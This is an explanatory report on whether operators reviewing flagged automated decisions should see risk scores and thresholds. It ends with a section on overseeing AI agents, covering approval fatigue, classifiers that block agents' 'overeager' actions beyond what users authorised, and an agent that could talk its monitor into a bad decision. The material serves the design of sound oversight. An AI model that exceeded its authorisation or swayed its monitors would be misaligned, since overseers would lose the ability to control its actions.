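Explaining a recommendation should make it easier for the operator to check, but it can also make the recommendation easier to accept. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators and 48 projects from a health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. Evaluators decided which projects should advance. They worked alone, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these three conditions.

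Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw AI recommendations were 19% more likely than those working alone to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions. Adding the rationale increased compliance without improving the decisions, and there were signs that it led evaluators to reject more unconventional projects with high potential.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, reports that the rationale made no significant difference when the AI rejected a project on factual criteria. On matters of judgement, evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one. The 72 experts responded in much the same way as the 156 other evaluators. The rationale was therefore most persuasive where evaluators had the least to check it against. In a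 benefits agency, a rationale might sway staff more on whether a claimant's story is credible than on what he earns.

The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so they can show that the rationale increased agreement, but not why. Evaluators may have looked for faults that fitted the rationale, or sensibly deferred to a good argument. Matters of judgement have no agreed right answer that could show which happened. Mouse clicks provide some evidence, since evaluators who engaged more with the AI's factual objections overrode them more often, but they may have clicked more because they already doubted the objections. The experiment doesn't test anchoring, because evaluators made pass-or-fail decisions without giving an estimate first.

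Newer clinical results suggest that training offers some protection. In a study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Explanations from a language model increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the effect fades sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

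The study also shows why the right amount of deference varies from case to case. The AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image contained unusual features or irrelevant marks. A doctor who trusted the AI equally on both kinds of image would rely on it too little on the first and too much on the second. The reported results show that people relied on wrong advice, but they don't distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias.

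Explanations may not always increase compliance. In *Why employees trust AI models they don't understand*, Martinez describes a study of stocking decisions for 425 products in 186 shops of a luxury fashion company. Employees followed an algorithm they could not interpret more often than one they could. One possible reason is that people who understand a rule can more easily think of exceptions to it. The comparison measured compliance, so it can't show whether this is the reason.

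Some explanations also give people good reasons to reject a recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. When their bonuses depended on repayment, however, they sought predictions but avoided explanations, as if they preferred not to know. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when they provided new information and made decisions more accurate. The first result concerns conflicting goals more than any of the three explanations, since a lender who overrides a discriminatory recommendation may still agree that it would make money.

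The agency should therefore ask whether an operator can check an explanation. She can check a reported mismatch between wage records and a bank statement against the documents, but a fluent paragraph arguing that the refusal is probably wrong gives her nothing to check and only makes its conclusion sound convincing.

### People who ignore good advice

Operators can also rely on a display too little. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some used a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and some used a "fair" AI that ignored both. The AI gave each applicant an overall grade, one of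 the closer parallels to a risk score. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had performed in an earlier task.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Even when the AI had graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and participants with AI earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

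But the grades changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. An agency that measured only how often its operators followed a score could conclude that they were suitably independent and miss a consistent shift against one group.

Participants stated their preferences before seeing any advice, so the researchers could test for one form of confirmation bias. If people used the AI selectively to justify what they already wanted, their preferences should have influenced their choices more with AI than without it. The researchers found no such difference. They nevertheless conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. That could happen without bias, because a person and an AI with the same preferences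 will often make the same choice. The experiment did not ask for numerical estimates, so it can't measure anchoring. The lost earnings suggest that participants deferred less than was in their financial interest, though following the generic AI would have meant more discrimination.

Thirteen participants took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI.

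### From answers to flags and thresholds

A threshold would give operators some of that guidance. But unlike an AI's answer to a question about surgery or a film, it also shows what their employer wants. Operators might follow it as an instruction even if the number doesn't change how they read the evidence, and an experiment on anchoring would not reveal this.

Operators also have much less reason to defer to a flag than participants had to defer to the answers in these experiments. GPT-4 was right on 75% of Recchia and colleagues' questions, so participants who accepted everything would have done fairly well. With a threshold of 65, only 17% of the agency's flagged decisions are wrong. An operator who reversed every one would correct 138 errors a week and overturn 655 correct decisions. Even operators who catch every error do more harm than good if they overturn more than about 21% of the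 correct decisions they read, assuming a wrongful override does as much harm as an uncorrected error.

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) compares the criterion a person uses when working alone with the criteria the same person uses with a decision aid, both after a warning and when no warning appears. An experiment would show a bias only if operators moved their criterion further than the flag's reliability justifies. Evidence that people follow an AI's answers too readily doesn't establish how far they would move their criterion after a flag that is usually false.

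There is less evidence on thresholds themselves. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who use a risk-assessment tool and varies the score at which the tool makes a positive prediction, from 3 to 6. Moving this cut-off changes the tool's measured effect on whether judges decide correctly, because it changes how many positive predictions they receive. The model doesn't test how people react to seeing the cut-off. Because the judges are simulated, it also can't show which psychological bias real judges would have.

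The students in Botzer and colleagues' simulated factory had set their own cut-offs, so they knew what they were. But to help the agency, an experiment would need to compare operators who see a threshold set by someone else with operators who don't see it.

Showing operators the threshold could influence them in either direction. An operator who saw that the new refusal scored 67 against a threshold of 65 would know that it only just qualified for review. Its chance of being wrong is about 8%, compared with an average of 17% for flagged decisions, so she could rightly become less suspicious. But she might exaggerate the difference between scores on either side of the threshold. To test the effect, the agency could give two groups of operators the same files, scores and flags, and show the threshold to only one group.

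There is slightly more evidence for showing how often flags are right, since similar information helped the students in Botzer and colleagues' experiment. The agency could state beside each flag that 17% of flagged decisions turn out to be wrong. The operator would then have reason to read the file carefully and to expect that the system's decision was probably right. But the students were setting alarms for simple products, so the agency would need to test whether the figure also helps people reading claim files.

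## Deciding when to show the threshold to the operator

The refusal that scored 67 is in the operator's queue because the agency's threshold is 65. The agency could show her the threshold on screen, teach it in training, withhold it until she has judged the claim, or never tell her. Whatever it chooses, she needs to know what the threshold is for. A score of 65 or more means the decision has at least a 5% chance of being wrong, which is enough to justify spending ten minutes reading the file but not enough to justify reversing the refusal.

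Reversing a decision takes stronger evidence than opening the file. Suppose, as before, that leaving a wrong decision in place costs 50 units. If reversing a correct one costs 10 and p is the chance that the decision is wrong, she should reverse it when

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 10,

which means when p is above one in six. If a wrongful reversal also costs 50, p has to be above one half.

### Six ways to disclose a threshold

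| Option | What the operator knows when she first judges the claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Always visible | The score, the threshold and the gap between them | The numbers can change how she reads the file |
| Taught in training, absent from the case screen | Flagged files score at least 65 | She can't tell a 66 from a 90 |
| Shown after a blind judgement | The contents of the file | Each case takes longer |
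| Available on request | Whatever she asks for | If she always asks, the threshold is always visible |
| Known only to a second reviewer | The contents of the file | The agency pays for two people, and the second can be biased too |
| Never shown | The contents of the file | She never learns how her judgement compares with the score |

Training can cover more than the number. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on human review of automated decisions, lists topics that may be important in reviewers' training, including the algorithm's limitations, how often it makes mistakes and how to recognise output that is probably wrong. Part of the list comes from draft guidance by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. An operator who has learned that 17% of flagged decisions are wrong has a sensible starting point for judging each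 one, even if her screen shows no score.

People who oversee AI also seem to want this background. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They asked for a clear explanation of their task and some insight into how the system reached its marks. These workshops were about what overseers need, so they don't show that such information makes people more accurate. But an operator who never learns why files reach her is likely to have the same complaint.

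If operators can choose whether to see the score, they might ask for it only when they are unsure, or they might ask every time because it saves effort. People don't always choose the information that would improve their decisions, as the lenders in Chan's experiment showed. An agency that offers the score on request should record when operators ask for it and whether they had already reached a judgement.

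The last option is hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, under which overseers should be able to interpret the system's output. An operator could judge claims well without seeing a score, but someone involved in oversight has to be able to see and question it.

### The case for showing it

Extra information usually improves an ideal reasoner's decisions, and it can't make them worse on average, because she could always ignore it.

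Suppose the operator finds a discrepancy in the wage records that is ten times as common among wrong refusals as among correct ones. If she knows only that the file was flagged, she starts from the average odds for flagged decisions, 138 wrong to 655 correct. Multiplying by ten gives a 68% chance that the refusal is wrong. If she also knows that the file scored 67, she starts from the lower odds at that score, about 0.083, and arrives at 45%. If a wrongful reversal is as bad as a miss, she would reverse the refusal when she knows only about the flag, but knowing the score would let her avoid a reversal that would probably be a mistake.

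The calculation assumes that the score didn't already take the discrepancy into account. If it did, she would be counting the same evidence twice, and she can avoid that only if she knows what the score is based on.

Extra information can make real operators perform worse, because they can misuse it or stop looking for themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people who saw more precise AI assessments put in nearly 40% less effort and were less accurate overall than with less precise ones. In the experiments described in the previous section, displaying wrong conclusions led people to make worse judgements. Anyone who wants to withhold a threshold should be able to explain which of these problems they expect, because otherwise withholding it only makes the operator's job harder.

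Disclosure also has practical benefits. An operator who sees the scores can read the most doubtful files first and spend less time on those that barely qualified. Operators who share a threshold, and a rule for what to do above it, should treat similar claims more consistently than the ultrasound technicians in the Air Force study did.

Accountability is the strongest of these reasons for a public agency. If a claimant asks why nobody corrected the refusal of his claim, the agency must be able to explain what the operator knew and what it expected of her. A clear rule also protects the operator. The Dutch authority describes a handbook that told the Polish employment advisors that the system recorded every change they made. The advisors rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. An operator has less to fear from such a record if she can point to a written standard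 for overriding.

Consistency is a drawback, however, when the score is misleading, because all the operators who see it may make the same mistake. A second operator's agreement is then weak evidence that the decision is right.

### The case for judging first

An operator's review is most useful when it doesn't depend on the score. In the calculation above, the operator multiplied the odds from the score by the strength of the evidence she found in the file. This works only if the score didn't affect how she judged that evidence. Suppose that seeing a score of 67 made her treat the discrepancy in the wage records as twenty times as common among wrong refusals as among correct ones, when the true figure is ten. She would put the chance of an error at 62% instead of 45% and reverse a refusal that she should have left alone. The score would have influenced her twice, through the starting odds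 and through her reading of the wage records.

A blind judgement also gives the agency information about its operators. When an operator records her view before seeing the score, the agency can compare the two. If she sees the score first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether she found the same problem independently or deferred to the number.

Forensic science has a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking, associated with the psychologist Itiel Dror. An examiner comparing a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print first studies the crime-scene print and records its features. She sees the suspect's print only afterwards, so she can't search a smudged mark for details she already knows from the suspect's print. She may then revise her notes within limits, but she must document the changes.

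The agency could arrange a review in the same way. The operator would read the claim and its documents, then record a provisional judgement with her reasons. Her screen would next show any specific check the decision had failed, such as one comparing wage records with a bank statement. After that, it would show the score and threshold. She could revise her judgement at each step, and the agency would keep every version. In the strictest form, she would decide the claim before learning that the system had refused it.

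The Dutch authority's draft supports the reasoning behind this. It warns that what a reviewer sees first, such as that someone has been marked as a potential fraudster, can anchor later judgements, and that a red score can imply fraud where there is none. It cites research by Green and Chen (2021) in which people were more likely to judge something a risk when the algorithm's result included a risk score. The draft suggests explaining scores, because a figure such as 0.5 means little without context, but doesn't recommend hiding them.

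The draft's advice on blind judgements is narrower than the procedure above, because neither of the two measures it suggests requires one on every case. An organisation can test whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgement by asking them to make several decisions before the algorithm provides any input, and then comparing the results. The authority calls this cognitive forcing. It also suggests regularly giving reviewers decisions to make without the algorithm, so that the work doesn't become routine. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance calls for interfaces that prevent automation bias and for monitoring that includes override rates.

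Researchers have studied the order of human and AI judgement. *Who Goes First?* (2022) examines workflow in clinical imaging and involved veterinary radiologists. It cites *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which reports that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI. The agency would need to know what replaces that reliance, because an operator who follows the score less often will avoid some of its mistakes but may also reject it when it is right. In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals ignored a good deal of useful advice even without making a blind judgement first.

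Having operators record a judgement before they see the score doesn't guarantee that they will assess the score fairly afterwards either. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, participants recorded their own estimates before seeing GPT-4's answers. They did all their research after seeing the answers, and it still made them more confident in the wrong ones. If the agency wants an independent judgement, the operator should finish searching the file before the score appears.

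### Automating, assigning and disclosing

The agency has already chosen to let the system's answer stand for 9,207 claims and send 793 to people. Agarwal and colleagues treat this choice and the choice of what to show people as one design problem. For each case, a designer can let the AI decide or give the case to a person, and can show that person all, some or none of the AI's assessment.

Their method depends on a curve, V(x), which gives the share of cases people classify correctly when they see that the AI assigns probability x to "true". The designer compares V(x) with the AI's accuracy. For example, a calibrated AI is correct on 80% of the statements it gives an 80% chance of being true. The AI should decide the cases where people would be less accurate than the AI, and a person should decide the rest. The shape of the curve determines how much the designer should show that person.

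To estimate the curve, the researchers recruited 1,501 Americans online and asked each of them to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, whereas following the AI would have been right only half the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

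The researchers favour full disclosure for the cases people decide because the curve of people's predicted accuracy against the AI's probability was roughly U-shaped, or convex. From the first stage, they predicted that people would be right about 73% of the time when the AI's probability was 24%, and 79% when it was 81%. If a designer mixed such statements and told people only that 57% of the mixture was true, predicted accuracy would be 64%, lower than for either kind of statement shown with its own probability. If confident assessments had made people much lazier, the curve could have had another shape, and hiding some assessments would have helped.

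A second group of participants then tried five designs. The times below are averages over all statements, counting zero for those the AI decided.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the share of these statements that are true | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
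| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | Only the share of all statements that are true | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

When people decided every case, showing them the AI's probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, even though they used outside sources less often. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the rest made no significant difference. People can't learn much from an uncertain assessment. Similarly, participants in Jain and colleagues' study gained little from an AI's ratings of the sentences that were hardest for it to rate. Choosing the right cases for people to review therefore mattered more than what they were shown.

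In the experiment, three coarse signals worked as well as exact probabilities, so the agency could perhaps show operators a band instead of a score. That would at least stop them from reading meaning into the difference between 66 and 67. But participants saw a number for each band, so the experiment doesn't test coloured labels, which may carry the associations the Dutch authority warns about.

The study also found that participants made too little use of the AI's assessment, almost entirely because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. If operators are similarly overconfident, asking them for a blind judgement first could make them hold on to it when the score gives them good reason to reconsider.

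The experiment didn't test designs that begin with the person's judgement. People who saw the AI's assessment always saw it before they answered, partly because the researchers thought people who answered first might exaggerate their views to influence the outcome. The researchers calculated that a statistical model combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities would be right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the best design they tested. However, those answers came from people who had already seen the AI's assessment and may have searched less as a result, so the calculation doesn't show what independent judgements would add.

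The agency can't copy the cut-offs from this study. The study counted both kinds of mistake equally, and by that standard the system should decide the refusal that scored 67 without an operator, since that refusal has about a 92% chance of being correct. The agency reviews it because missing an error is much worse than spending time on a review. It could use the same method with its own weights for missed errors and reviews in place of accuracy, but it would have to estimate the curve from its own operators. Participants in the study also learned the right answer after each statement, and operators who review benefits decisions rarely do.

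Better AI also changes the best design. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, they estimated that people should still decide a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o. Having people decide those statements brought a negligible gain over letting the AI decide everything.

A public agency may not have that option. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects generally can't be based on automated processing alone, unless an exception applies, such as a specific law with suitable safeguards. An EU agency would need such an exception for the 9,207 decisions that take effect without anyone reading them. Its review of the other 793 must also be meaningful. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Toelichting op het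 verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanatory note to the country's tax administration, states that reviewers must be able and willing to go against the algorithm, and shouldn't be too quick to accept its output or its reason for selecting a case. If time pressure or a confusing system prevents reviewers from contributing meaningfully, the decision may still count as solely automated.

### What each option would cost the agency

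Suppose the agency tries three options on its 793 flagged decisions, of which 138 are wrong and 655 correct. The rates here are invented. When operators always see the score and threshold, they correct 80% of the errors but reverse 12% of the correct decisions, because they expect to find something wrong. Blind operators correct 70% of the errors and wrongly reverse 4% of the correct decisions. With delayed disclosure, operators correct 78% and wrongly reverse 6%, but each case takes half a unit of time (five minutes) longer.

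A missed error costs 50 units. The table leaves out the basic cost of the reviews, which is the same for all three options.

| | Visible | Blind | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 27.6 | 41.4 | 30.4 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 78.6 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| Cost of extra time | 0 | 0 | 396 |
| Total if a wrongful reversal costs 10 | 2,166 | 2,332 | 2,307 |
| Total if a wrongful reversal costs 50 | 5,310 | 3,380 | 3,879 |

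The agency should show operators the threshold if wrongful reversals do little harm, and hide it if wrongful reversals are as harmful as missed errors. The better choice switches when a wrongful reversal does about 13 units of harm.

When an operator at a benefits agency wrongly reverses a refusal, the agency may later recover some of the overpayment, but when she wrongly reverses an award, someone who is entitled to the income loses it. The agency could therefore show the threshold for refusals and hide it for awards. But it shouldn't assume that overpayments are harmless to claimants, who may have spent the money by the time the agency asks for it back.

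Delayed disclosure is never the cheapest option here because the extra five minutes cancel out its benefit, even though it misses almost as few errors as the visible threshold and produces half as many wrongful reversals. If the agency could cut the added time to two minutes, perhaps by asking for a single rating and one reason, delayed disclosure would be cheapest when a wrongful reversal cost between about 7.5 and 30 units.

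The extra time matters even more if the agency can't hire. Five more minutes on each of 793 files adds up to 66 hours a week. Without those hours, operators could review only about 530 files, and the threshold would have to rise to about 67. They would correct about 95 of the 121 errors in those files, while blind operators reviewing all 793 files would correct about 97.

A second reviewer can make blind judgement safer. Blind operators in the example reverse about 123 decisions a week, 26 of them wrongly. Suppose a colleague who can see the score and threshold spends ten minutes checking each reversal before it takes effect, stops half of the wrongful ones and lets all the others through. Her checks use 123 units and save 655 if a wrongful reversal counts as 50, but only 131 if it counts as 10. She wouldn't find any of the 41 errors that the operators missed, because she sees only reversals.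 The agency could also send her decisions scoring 70 or more that operators left unchanged.

These results depend on the invented rates. If visible scores led operators to reverse only 5% of correct decisions, showing the scores would be the cheapest option at either cost. The agency has to measure the rates in trials with its own operators.

### What a blind operator still knows

Hiding the score and threshold doesn't fully blind the operator. If only flagged files reach her queue, she knows that each one scored at least 65 or, if she doesn't know the threshold, that something made it look doubtful. She can still expect to find an error, but she doesn't know how strongly to expect one.

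Mixing in unflagged files weakens this clue. In its draft, the Dutch authority suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm didn't select, so that reviewers can't blindly trust its output. In its note to the tax administration, the authority also recommends comparing a random sample with the algorithm's selections to see whether the algorithm selects some group too often.

The agency already audits 400 random unflagged decisions a week, and could put them in the same queue as the flagged ones. The operator would then see 1,193 files, a third of them unflagged. About 12% of the decisions in her queue would be wrong, compared with 17% in a queue of flagged files alone, but still six times the base rate of 2%. Adding as many unflagged files as flagged ones would lower the share to 9%, but reviewing the unflagged files would take 132 hours a week, compared with 67 for the present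 audit.

A mixed queue has its own problems. Blind operators who wrongly reverse 4% of correct decisions would reverse about 16 of the 400 audited ones each week, so someone should check those reversals before they take effect. Ordinary operators may also miss errors that the audit's experienced staff would find, so the audit would take longer to detect a decline in the system. The agency would do better to also have experienced staff decide the 400 files separately. It also has to make flagged and unflagged files look alike, because operators will soon notice if, for example, flagged files arrive in the morning and the others in the afternoon.

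The agency shouldn't deceive its operators about any of this. It can tell them that the queue contains both kinds of file and roughly how many decisions in it are wrong. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the participants who weren't shown the AI's assessments also knew what share of their statements were true.

Blinding works much better for the 300 decisions a week that would stop a housing payment. Operators review all of them because of their consequences, so they can't infer anything about a decision's score from its being in the queue.

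### Choosing an option

The agency can settle the matter by answering four questions in order. An early answer may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is there time for an independent judgement? If the harm would happen before an operator could read the evidence, she should see the flag and threshold immediately, with the action that the agency expects. This applies to a duty manager who learns at night that thousands of wrong refusals will go out in the morning. A benefits operator with ten minutes per file can judge first.
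2. Is the metric good enough to show? A score that doesn't separate wrong decisions from correct ones, or that is badly calibrated near the threshold, should stay off the screen until someone has fixed it. If the metric points to a fact that the operator can check, such as a mismatch between two documents, she should see that fact before her final decision, whatever the agency does with the number.
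3. Can operators judge these cases without the score? The agency can find out by giving them past files whose correct outcome it knows. If they do little better than guessing, a blind judgement will use up time and add almost no information. They need training or better evidence, and a visible threshold won't provide either.
4. Which mistake is worse, and can anyone undo it? If the agency can cheaply correct a wrongful reversal, the threshold should be visible. If not, operators should judge first, and the time it takes determines whether they see the score afterwards. When a mistake is irreversible, a second reviewer who knows the score should look at the case before the decision takes effect.

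Organisations may find the question about the metric harder than they expect. The Dutch authority's note reports on more than 100 tools that the tax administration uses to select cases for extra attention. Staff had based the selection criteria on general experience for 40% of the tools, and on statistical analysis for fewer than 10%. The authority doesn't accept experience as a demonstrable, objective justification, but it does accept that a fixed threshold can be justified where statistical analysis confirms that higher amounts carry more financial risk. An organisation that can't explain why its threshold is 65 can't give a useful answer to an operator who asks about it.

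The same agency may need to show the threshold for some decisions and hide it for others. The operator has time to read the file on the refusal that scored 67, and the invented score is well calibrated. If trials confirm that operators can judge such files and a wrongful reversal costs 10 units, the agency should show the threshold along with the 17% error rate for flagged decisions. For the housing payments, the operator should decide whether to approve each stop before seeing the score or threshold. A tenant could lose her home if the operator wrongly approves a stop, so a colleague who can see the score should check each approval before the payment ends.

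## Thresholds for human intervention in AI agents and at AI laboratories

The operator who approves stopping a housing payment judges one decision, with the evidence in one file. An AI agent is harder to oversee because it takes many actions in a row, and together they can do harm even when each one looks harmless.

Suppose the agency assigns an agent to resolve discrepancies in wage records. The agent emails the cleaner's employer to ask for a corrected record within five days. It sends a reminder on the fourth day, marks the evidence as missing on the sixth, and then closes the claim under a rule for incomplete files. An operator asked to approve each step would probably approve all four, because each follows the agency's rules. But together, the steps end the cleaner's benefit because his employer did not reply in time.

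To catch this, the operator has to review either the agent's plan or its log. She can reject a bad plan before it does any harm, but this plan would have looked sensible, and an agent can depart from a plan she has approved. A log records what the agent did, but she may not read it until the claim has closed, and a long run produces more entries than she can check in ten minutes. The agency therefore has to decide what should make her look while the agent is still working.

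### Four triggers for a review

| Trigger | In the invented agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | The operator approves every email to an employer | Nearly all of these emails are harmless, so she stops reading them |
| Reversibility | She approves every closure of a claim | She sees the last step without the ones that led to it |
| A monitor's risk score | A second model scores each action, and she reviews those above a threshold | Every step can score low |
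| Accumulated deviation from the task | A monitor compares the whole run with the task and alerts her when they diverge | Someone has to define the task well enough to recognise a departure from it |

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs human approval for certain kinds of action. Routine, low-risk actions go ahead inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the internet. An action that goes outside the sandbox needs approval, which the user can give once or for the whole session. This rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to estimate how likely an action is to do harm.

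Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that is also based partly on reversibility. Claude Code can read files freely and edit those in the user's project, since the user can restore earlier versions. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them. The classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logging or altering shared systems.

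Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to review them all. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an organisation whose agents took 10,000 actions a day would need 80 approvals a day. But Claude classified each action in isolation, and viewed that way, closing the cleaner's claim could easily pass for a routine database update.

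The simplest measure of accumulated deviation is a count of blocked actions. In auto mode, Claude Code returns control to the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If these mistakes were independent, three in a row would almost never happen by chance, but an agent would reach 20 wrongful blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. An organisation with very long sessions may therefore do better with a running total that falls when nothing goes wrong, like the one the agency uses for its audits. Neither count would have helped the cleaner, because the agent in his case did nothing that a rule would block.

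### How people respond to permission prompts

Coding agents provide the best published data on how people handle approval requests. Claude Code used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The company suspects approval fatigue, in which people click through requests without reading them, much as operators stop responding to alarms that are usually false.

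The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are careful. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, a company has to include requests it knows are dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for permission to run them. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session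 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have worked faster or less carefully from the start. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people working on real projects may do better. Anthropic reports only misses from this experiment, but the comparison also needs the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%. The classifier's 0.4% false alarm rate in the earlier test suggests that it didn't outperform the testers by blocking everything, but that test used different commands.

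Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its permission requests, so they seem more critical of plans. The higher rejection rate isn't evidence that they are better at spotting danger in plans, because they may just prefer another approach. But users reviewing a plan can judge whether it matches what they want done, which they know better than the agent does.

Frequent permission prompts also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed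 every command that began with the word "python". A threshold low enough to send people too many requests can therefore lead them to review fewer dangerous actions than a higher threshold would.

Experienced users give an agent more autonomy but also interrupt it more often. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops), and experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching for moments when they need to step in. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same data less favourably, stressing that experienced users don't intervene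 much more often.

The figures fit both readings. Users who have turned off prompts can object only by interrupting, while new users can object at the prompt, so some of the increase in interruptions may be objections that would otherwise have been made at the prompt. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing context or a correction in 32%, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. An organisation would need to know what share of harmful actions users stopped, but the study doesn't show this.

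The share of actions with some form of human involvement was also lower on highly complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). According to Anthropic, this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users, who grant more independence, may bring more of the complex tasks.

### Automatic reviewers in place of prompts

Both companies responded by having another model handle most approvals. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

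Anthropic made a similar change the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026. Auto mode also suspends the broadest rules users wrote to avoid prompts, because those rules would let commands skip the classifier.

An automatic reviewer needs a threshold too. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, a quick first check that leans toward blocking and a slower second one that re-examines whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic tested both on harmless actions and on 52 real "overeager" ones, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised:

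| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about nine of them, along with 849 harmless actions. Both stages together would block about eight, along with 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage means missing roughly one more dangerous action but avoiding about 800 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if missing that action does less than about 800 times the harm of a false alarm. The miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

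The classifier judges the agent's actions without reading its explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Explanations also swayed the evaluators in Lane and colleagues' experiment, so an operator reviewing a log could read the task and the actions before the agent's account of them.

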